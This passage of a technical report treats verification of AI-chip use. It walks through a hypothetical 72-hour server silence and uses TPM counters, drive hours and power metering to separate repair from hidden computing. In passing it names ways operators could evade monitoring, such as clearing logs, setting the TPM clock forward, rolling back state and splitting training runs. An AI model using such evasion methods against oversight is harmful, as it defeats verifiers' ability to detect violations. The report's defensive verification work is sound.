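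Lacko and Švenda found no unexplained mismatches in 1,000 laboratory boots of each systemd version. The true mismatch rate is therefore probably below about 0.3%, which could still mean up to about 30 mismatches in 10,000 restarts. The tests used virtual machines with fixed software, so the result does not cover failing hardware or unexpected updates.

A separate page of NVIDIA's *Known Issues* reports a measured rate of about one GPU reset in 17,000 failing to complete. A second reset fixes the fault. At that rate, an operator who reset each of 10,000 GPUs every 60 days would need to repeat three or four resets a year. Each time all the GPUs in an eight-GPU server are reset, the chance that at least one needs a second reset is only about 1 in 2,100. The fault could easily explain an occasional extra reset somewhere in a large data centre, but it is an unlikely explanation for one in a particular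 server.

False-alarm rates matter because tampering may be rare. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 silences, ten involve tampering, and all ten leave a suspicious record. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 100 of the other silences will leave one too, so only about 9% of the suspicious records will come from tampering. With a rate of 0.1%, about half will.

Before it has to judge a real gap in reporting, a verifier can ask operators to restart, update and repair some machines under observation, and record how often this innocent activity produces suspicious evidence. These tests would also give the verifier examples of each fault to compare with later failures.

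## Reconstructing a silent interval from the combined records

In a hypothetical case, a server with eight accelerators sends its last hourly report at 6 am on a Monday and its next one at 6 am on Thursday, after 72 hours of silence. The operator says that the power failed at 7 am on Monday and returned at 5 am on Thursday, and that the server then restarted once. If this is true, the server had power for only two of the 72 hours.

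| | Operator's account | Signed evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts | 1 | resetCount rose from 112 to 116 |
| Time with power | 2 hours | Clock advanced from 1,000 to 1,052 hours |
| Host software | Unchanged | The same PCR values |
| Accelerator firmware | Unchanged | The same versions and hashes on all eight accelerators |

The verifier had enrolled an owner key and an endorsement key in the TPM, and both still produce valid signatures. This is good evidence that nobody replaced or cleared the TPM during the silence, so the verifier can compare Monday's numbers with Thursday's.

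### What the counters establish

The TPM reset four times, but the operator declared only one restart, so three resets are unexplained. The silent interval therefore includes the rest of run 112, all of runs 113, 114 and 115, and the beginning of run 116.

Unsteady mains power could explain the extra resets. If the server starts automatically, it might have started and lost power three times on Thursday morning before the supply settled. A technician who arrived at the end could honestly report one restart.

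The Clock reading is much harder to explain. Two hours of power should have moved Clock forward by between half an hour and 2.3 hours, allowing for a 15% error and one unclean stop. Clock actually advanced by 52 hours. Dividing by the fastest and slowest permitted rates converts this to real time:

52 / 1.15 = 45.2 hours

52 / 0.85 = 61.2 hours

The upper figure holds only if every stop was orderly. If all four were unclean and Clock lost a full saving interval at each, the upper limit would be (52 + 4 × 1.17) / 0.85 = 66.7 hours. The lower figure contradicts the operator's claim of two hours. Even with the worst-case clock error of 32.5%, it would be 39.2 hours, almost twenty times as long.

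Allowing for a 15% error, the TPM was without power for 5.3 to 26.8 hours. A power failure may well have occurred, but it did not last 70 hours.

The counters also show that the server did more than start briefly a few times. Suppose Thursday's signed time report gives a Time of one hour, so run 116 had lasted no more than about an hour. The remaining 51 hours on Clock belong to four runs, so at least one of them must have lasted 12.75 hours or more on Clock, which is at least 11 hours of real time.

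### Whether the Clock reading could mislead

These figures assume that nobody set Clock forward. If the operator's management software had corrected Clock to real time after start-up on Thursday morning, Clock would have been about 72 hours ahead of Monday's reading, not 52. A correction on Tuesday or Wednesday could have produced 52, but only if the server was running then, which the operator denies. Somebody could also have set Clock to an arbitrary value, but an operator would have little apparent reason to make its own account look false.

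State rollback would not explain the discrepancy either, because it can only lower the totals, so the true totals would be even further from the operator's. If someone had altered the TPM to report false values, none of its figures would be reliable, and the verifier would need to inspect the TPM itself.

A more serious possibility is that the server was on standby power. Perhaps the mains returned on Tuesday, and technicians tested the server, shut it down properly and left it plugged in. On a model that supplies its TPM from standby power, Clock would have kept counting. The operator's claim of 70 hours without power would still be false, but the accelerators would have done almost no work. Besides testing another server of the same model, the verifier can look for a record that advances only when the main power is on.

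### Comparing three accounts

The table compares the operator's account with two alternatives: technicians made undeclared repairs, or someone used the accelerators for undeclared computing. The verifier does not yet have the last three records in the table.

| Record | Operator's account | Undeclared repair | Undeclared computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| resetCount (up 4) | Up 1 | Up by several | Up by 1 or more |
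| Clock (up 52 hours) | Up 0.5 to 2.3 hours | Anything from minutes to the whole silence | Usually many hours |
| PCR values (same) | Same | Same if the last start-up used the approved software | Same if the last start-up used the approved software |
| Accelerator firmware (same) | Same | Same unless an update was part of the repair | Same unless someone left other firmware in place |
| Management controller's log | One long loss of mains power | Hardware errors, tests or new parts | Long runs with few hardware errors |
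| Drives' power-on hours | Up by about 2 | Up by many hours | Up by many hours |
| Energy the server used | Very little | Low, except during stress tests | High for many hours |

The operator's account conflicts with both the resetCount and Clock values. Unsteady power might explain the first discrepancy and standby power the second, but either explanation would mean the account was inaccurate as given.

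The other two accounts both fit all four of the verifier's records. Technicians looking for an intermittent fault might restart a server four times and leave it on for two days. Someone running a training job might also restart it four times, perhaps because the job kept crashing. The matching PCR values don't distinguish these accounts, because they describe only run 116. The 52 hours of power don't either, because Clock advances just as far on an idle server as on a busy one.

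These records can do little to help a verifier distinguish repair from hidden computing. Suppose, for illustration, that the verifier initially thinks repair is nine times as likely as hidden computing, and guesses that 10% of undeclared repairs and 40% of undeclared computing would produce records like these. The odds of repair to computing become 9 × 0.10 to 1 × 0.40, or 0.9 to 0.4, so the probability of computing rises from 10% to about 31%. This gives the verifier more reason to investigate, but the result depends mostly on its guesses. A record of what the accelerators were doing would be far more useful than a better guess.

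### Records from outside the TPM

The management controller usually logs events such as power losses, power-on commands and hardware faults. In this case, its log could show when the mains failed and whether each restart followed a power loss or a command. Repeated memory errors before a restart would support the repair account.

An operator with administrator access can usually clear this log and set the controller's clock. The log still provides useful details that the verifier can compare with signed evidence. If it lists two restarts when resetCount shows four, somebody has probably removed entries or the log has overwritten them. If the controller sent each entry to an outside party as the event happened, that copy would be much harder to rewrite.

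**Drive power-on hours.** Most server drives count the hours they have had power. Solid-state drives that use the common NVMe standard also count power cycles and unsafe shutdowns (losses of power without warning). These counters survive a power failure, and the drive's firmware usually comes from a different manufacturer than the TPM's.

Drives normally run on the server's main power, so their power-on hours can help test the standby explanation. If the drives recorded about two more hours while Clock advanced by 52, the host was probably off for most of that time. If they recorded about 50, the host was probably on. Some drives don't count time spent in low-power states, so a low figure is weaker evidence that the host was off than a high figure is that it was on.

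The drives' power-cycle counts can also help explain the four resets, because a warm reboot doesn't normally cut power to the drives. If each drive's count rose by only one, three of the resets were probably warm reboots, which would make unsteady mains power a less likely cause.

The drives do not sign these readings, and the host's software could change them on the way to the verifier. An inspector can avoid this by connecting the drives to a trusted computer. The inspector also needs their serial numbers and a reading from before the silence, because a lifetime total of 9,412 hours does not by itself show how many of those hours fell within three particular days.

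Elastic's *NVIDIA GPU OpenTelemetry Assets*, a guide to monitoring data from NVIDIA's GPUs, lists a counter of the energy each GPU has used since boot, in millijoules. If a GPU draws 100 watts when idle and 700 when busy, the counter would rise by 360 million in an idle hour and 2.52 billion in a busy one.

That is a large difference, but here the counter would cover only the hour or so since the last start-up, when the operator was preparing to reconnect. It would have been much more informative if the server had never restarted. The reading also reaches the verifier through host software, without its own signature.

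**Power metering.** A meter on the server's power cable can come closer to answering whether the accelerators were busy. Suppose the whole server draws 2 kilowatts when idle and 10 kilowatts at full power. An idle server would use 104 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in 52 hours, and a fully loaded one would use 520. For a reading in between, the verifier can calculate the equivalent number of hours at full power:

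full-power hours = (energy used − idle power × powered hours) / (full power − idle power)

If the meter recorded 260 kWh, the result is (260 − 2 × 52) / (10 − 2) = 19.5 hours. The uncertainty in the powered time changes this only moderately, to 21.2 hours if the powered time was 45.2 hours and to 15.8 if it was 66.7. The accelerators could also have worked for longer at less than full power, so the result measures the amount of work more than its duration.

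A repair can use a lot of energy too, because technicians often run stress tests on all the accelerators before returning a server to use. Scher and Thiergart think a workload would probably be hard to identify from power use alone if a state were trying to disguise it. They suggest that temporary access to the code could help by giving the verifier correctly labelled examples. Here, the operator could rerun the claimed stress test while the verifier records its power use. If the test drew a steady 10 kilowatts for an hour, it would use 10 kWh, which would not explain 400 kWh.

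The meter has to cover the server in question, because one server accounts for at most 0.05% of the power drawn by a 20-megawatt data centre. The electricity company's bill could confirm a failure of the whole site but would show little about this server. Baker and colleagues see power sensors as a way to monitor existing chips without replacing them, but they list sensor design, tamper-proof server enclosures and better models of how AI work uses power among the problems still to solve.

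Baker and colleagues also propose network taps, which intercept data passing between chips so that a verifier can check it against the declared work. A tap outside an eight-accelerator server would miss traffic among those accelerators. It could still show whether the server exchanged data with other machines during the silent interval, and therefore whether the server might have contributed to a larger training run.

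The verifier could also interview the technicians separately about the three unexplained restarts, asking who was present, which part failed, and what happened during the longest run. Baker and colleagues note that interviews need little new technology but that their value depends on how well accomplices can lie.

An operator may refuse to provide any of this. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could define refusal as a procedural violation, and that inspectors in nuclear non-proliferation may presume from a refusal that something more serious has happened. Without such a rule, an operator with damaging records has little reason to hand them over.

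### Counting the hours nobody can explain

If the evidence still doesn't show whether the chips were being repaired or were computing, the verifier can treat the hours as unexplained and assess whether they matter. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did. The verifier checks the register and calculates whether the chip-hours left unaccounted for would be enough for a violation.

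A cautious estimate for this server is 8 chips × 72 hours = 576 chip-hours. It uses the full silent interval instead of the 66.7-hour limit because the accelerators could have worked in another server while the host was off. Baker and colleagues are concerned with developers using thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 chips running for 60 days would provide 2.88 million chip-hours, as much as 5,000 silent intervals like this one.

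One such silence therefore matters little under a rule about very large training runs, though it might be serious under a rule that banned a much smaller activity. A verifier should keep a running total, since Scher and Thiergart warn that developers could spread a large training run across many smaller data centres. A thousand servers that each went silent five times in 60 days would reach the same 2.88 million.

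### Common patterns and what to request next

Other silent intervals will leave different combinations of records. For each combination, the table gives an innocent explanation, a suspicious one, and the record most likely to help tell them apart.

| Pattern after the silence | Innocent explanation | Suspicious explanation | Next record to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| resetCount rose more than declared and Clock advanced little | Unsteady power or failed starts | Short runs to change firmware or settings | Quotes and logs saved at each start-up |
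| resetCount rose as declared and Clock advanced by most of the silence | The network stayed down after the power returned | The server computed offline | Drive power-on hours and the server's power meter |
| Neither reset counter changed and Clock covers the whole silence | Only the network failed | Someone disconnected the server to compute unobserved | Power meter and network equipment logs |
| Neither reset counter changed but Clock advanced far too little | The clock is faulty | Someone altered the TPM | Earlier clock rates, then an inspection |
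| All counters fit a long power cut | The power failed | The accelerators ran in another server, or someone restored older TPM data | Camera footage, seals and site power records |
| The owner key is gone but the endorsement identity is the same | An administrator cleared the TPM for routine reasons | Someone cleared it to erase the counts | The notice the operator gave beforehand |
| The endorsement identity is new | A technician replaced a faulty board | Someone replaced a working board to hide its history | The old board and the counts in its TPM |
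| PCR values changed but firmware versions did not | An update or a new setting | Unapproved start-up software | The event log, compared with a laboratory baseline |
| Accelerator firmware is older | The newer release caused a fault | Someone wanted to use a known flaw | Security version numbers and fresh reports, before any reinstallation |
| Numbered reports have a gap | A power cut made the counter skip | The operator is withholding reports | The reports on either side and their hashes |
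| The server answers but the verifier gets no GPU result | The checking service is down | The operator is blocking the evidence | The GPUs' original signed reports |

The last pattern can occur when the machine is working correctly. Intel (2026) says that its attestation service can pass GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service for checking and returns no result if NVIDIA's service is unavailable. A long delay may also cause the verifier's nonce to expire. If the verifier stored only final results, it might record hours of silence even though the server answered every request.

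Several patterns can occur together, and a known fault may explain one but not the others. In the 72-hour case, a fault described in a manufacturer's notice, which makes a GPU need repeated resets, might explain the extra restarts. It would not explain the difference between two hours of powered time and at least 45.

### What to prepare before a silence

Much of the uncertainty in the 72-hour case would disappear if the server had saved a quote and its event log at every start-up. These could be the Clock readings in those quotes:

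| Run | Clock at the start | Clock at the end | Length on Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112, after the last report | 1,000 hours | 1,001 hours | 1 hour |
| 113 | 1,001 hours | 1,003 hours | 2 hours |
| 114 | 1,003 hours | 1,004 hours | 1 hour |
| 115 | 1,004 hours | 1,051 hours | 47 hours |
| 116, up to the first new report | 1,051 hours | 1,052 hours | 1 hour |

The table takes each run's ending value from the next start-up or, for run 116, from Thursday's report, so it assumes orderly shutdowns. The operator would need to explain one run of 47 hours on Clock, or 40.9 to 55.3 real hours, instead of 52 hours spread in an unknown pattern. The verifier would also know what software the host loaded at the start of that run.

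When the verifier enrols the TPM's keys, it should also record the identities of all eight accelerators, the drives' serial numbers and hours, and the server's power use when idle and busy. This information is easy to collect at enrolment but impossible to collect afterwards.

The verifier can archive reports from all eight GPUs at once, along with the TPM's quotes and event logs. Intel's service accepts evidence from up to eight GPUs in one request, and the GPUs in its sample result share a nonce.

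The certificates for the reference files in the same sample expire in October and December 2027, so resolving a dispute in 2028 might require proof that they were valid when the verifier first checked them. NVIDIA runs separate services for GPU evidence, reference measurements and certificate status, and a complete archive would include the responses from all three.

**A calibrated clock.** If earlier reports had shown that this TPM's Clock kept nearly perfect time, its 52-hour advance would mean the TPM had power for 52 to 56.7 hours, rather than 45.2 to 66.7. Most of the remaining uncertainty would come from the possibility of four unclean stops. The verifier could reduce this uncertainty by choosing a TPM that saves Clock every few seconds.

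While the server is silent, the operator needs a phone line or website for reporting restarts, repairs and board changes. If the technicians had sent three short notices on Monday and Tuesday, the extra resets would have supported their account.

**Control of the TPM.** Before relying on Clock, the parties should agree who holds owner and platform authority, since either is enough to set Clock forward. The host's firmware can replace the platform authority with a random value before starting the operating system, so that later software can't use it. The measurements in PCR 0 help the verifier check that the server runs firmware that does this. The operator and verifier could ask a third party to hold the owner authority, but this would slow ordinary administration. For example, the operator would need the third party's help to create a new counter.

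A permanent, signed reset count on each accelerator would include resets that happened while it was in another server, and a signed total of powered hours could include the time it ran there. A permanent energy total would be even more useful because it would also reflect how heavily the accelerator was used. At the same figures of 100 watts idle and 700 watts busy, an accelerator would use 5.2 kWh in 52 idle hours and 36.4 kWh in 52 busy hours, wherever it was installed.

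Intel's sample result for two Blackwell GPUs includes none of these. Scher and Thiergart describe an alternative in which a secure processor beside the accelerator saves snapshots of the accelerator's memory and compares them with the declared work. They think one version could be ready in under two years and fit existing chips. The snapshots would give more direct evidence of computing than any of the counters.

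### Whether anyone has to keep these records

The most relevant US proposal is the Chip Security Act, which aims to detect smuggling of advanced AI chips. It was not yet law in early December 2026. In November, the Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defence bill and that negotiations over the final text were continuing. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed a group of chip export bills for the first time.

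The act would require a way to check whether exported chips have reached a prohibited destination. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a House version proposed in June, allows several methods, including periodic inspections and location checks over a network. It also allows periodic "attestations", which here means a company's confirmation that it can account for its chips, not a signed report from the chips themselves.

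Huizenga's text would let the Commerce Department keep a record of each chip's location and user. If a security mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had stayed out of prohibited places, the department could also require a report, after allowing reasonable time for checks or repairs. A 72-hour silence might fall within that time. The reporting and record-keeping provisions do not mention boot logs, reset counts or clocks, and the act would not apply to chips inside the United States.

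*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes another version, a House committee text from March, that makes the reporting rule compulsory. Rehman, who has no legal background, argues that the location record should be compulsory too because it could later help verify a treaty. Even a compulsory record would help establish only where the server was during the silence, not whether its accelerators were computing.

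Among AI treaty proposals, the draft agreement on artificial superintelligence comes closest to requiring operators to keep device records, because it calls for continual checks on switched-off chips. However, inspectors could carry out those checks, so operators might not have to keep the records, and the draft is not binding. Depending on the country, general rules on cybersecurity or record-keeping may require some operators to keep server logs, but those logs might still omit the signed counters that a verifier needs.

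NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service collects some of the right information, but its use is voluntary. During development, NVIDIA described it as an opt-in service that customers install themselves. It is now generally available for free. According to NVIDIA, a program on each host sends data to a cloud service, where operators can see past power use, temperatures, errors and downtime. NVIDIA's (2026) description of the program also lists how busy each GPU is and how much of its memory is in use.

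In the 72-hour case, the cloud service would have preserved readings up to Monday morning outside the operator's premises. Those readings could show how much power the server normally used, but the service could receive nothing while the server was disconnected. The program also makes its data available to other software on site, so the operator might have a local copy of the missing readings, though it would be an ordinary file under the operator's control.

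The service checks GPU integrity once a day or on request, but only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It monitors older Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, but does not attest them. According to NVIDIA's *release notes*, the service's public interface gives access to all its data, including firmware and driver versions. With the operator's permission, a verifier could use that interface to keep its own copy of the data from the day the server goes into use.
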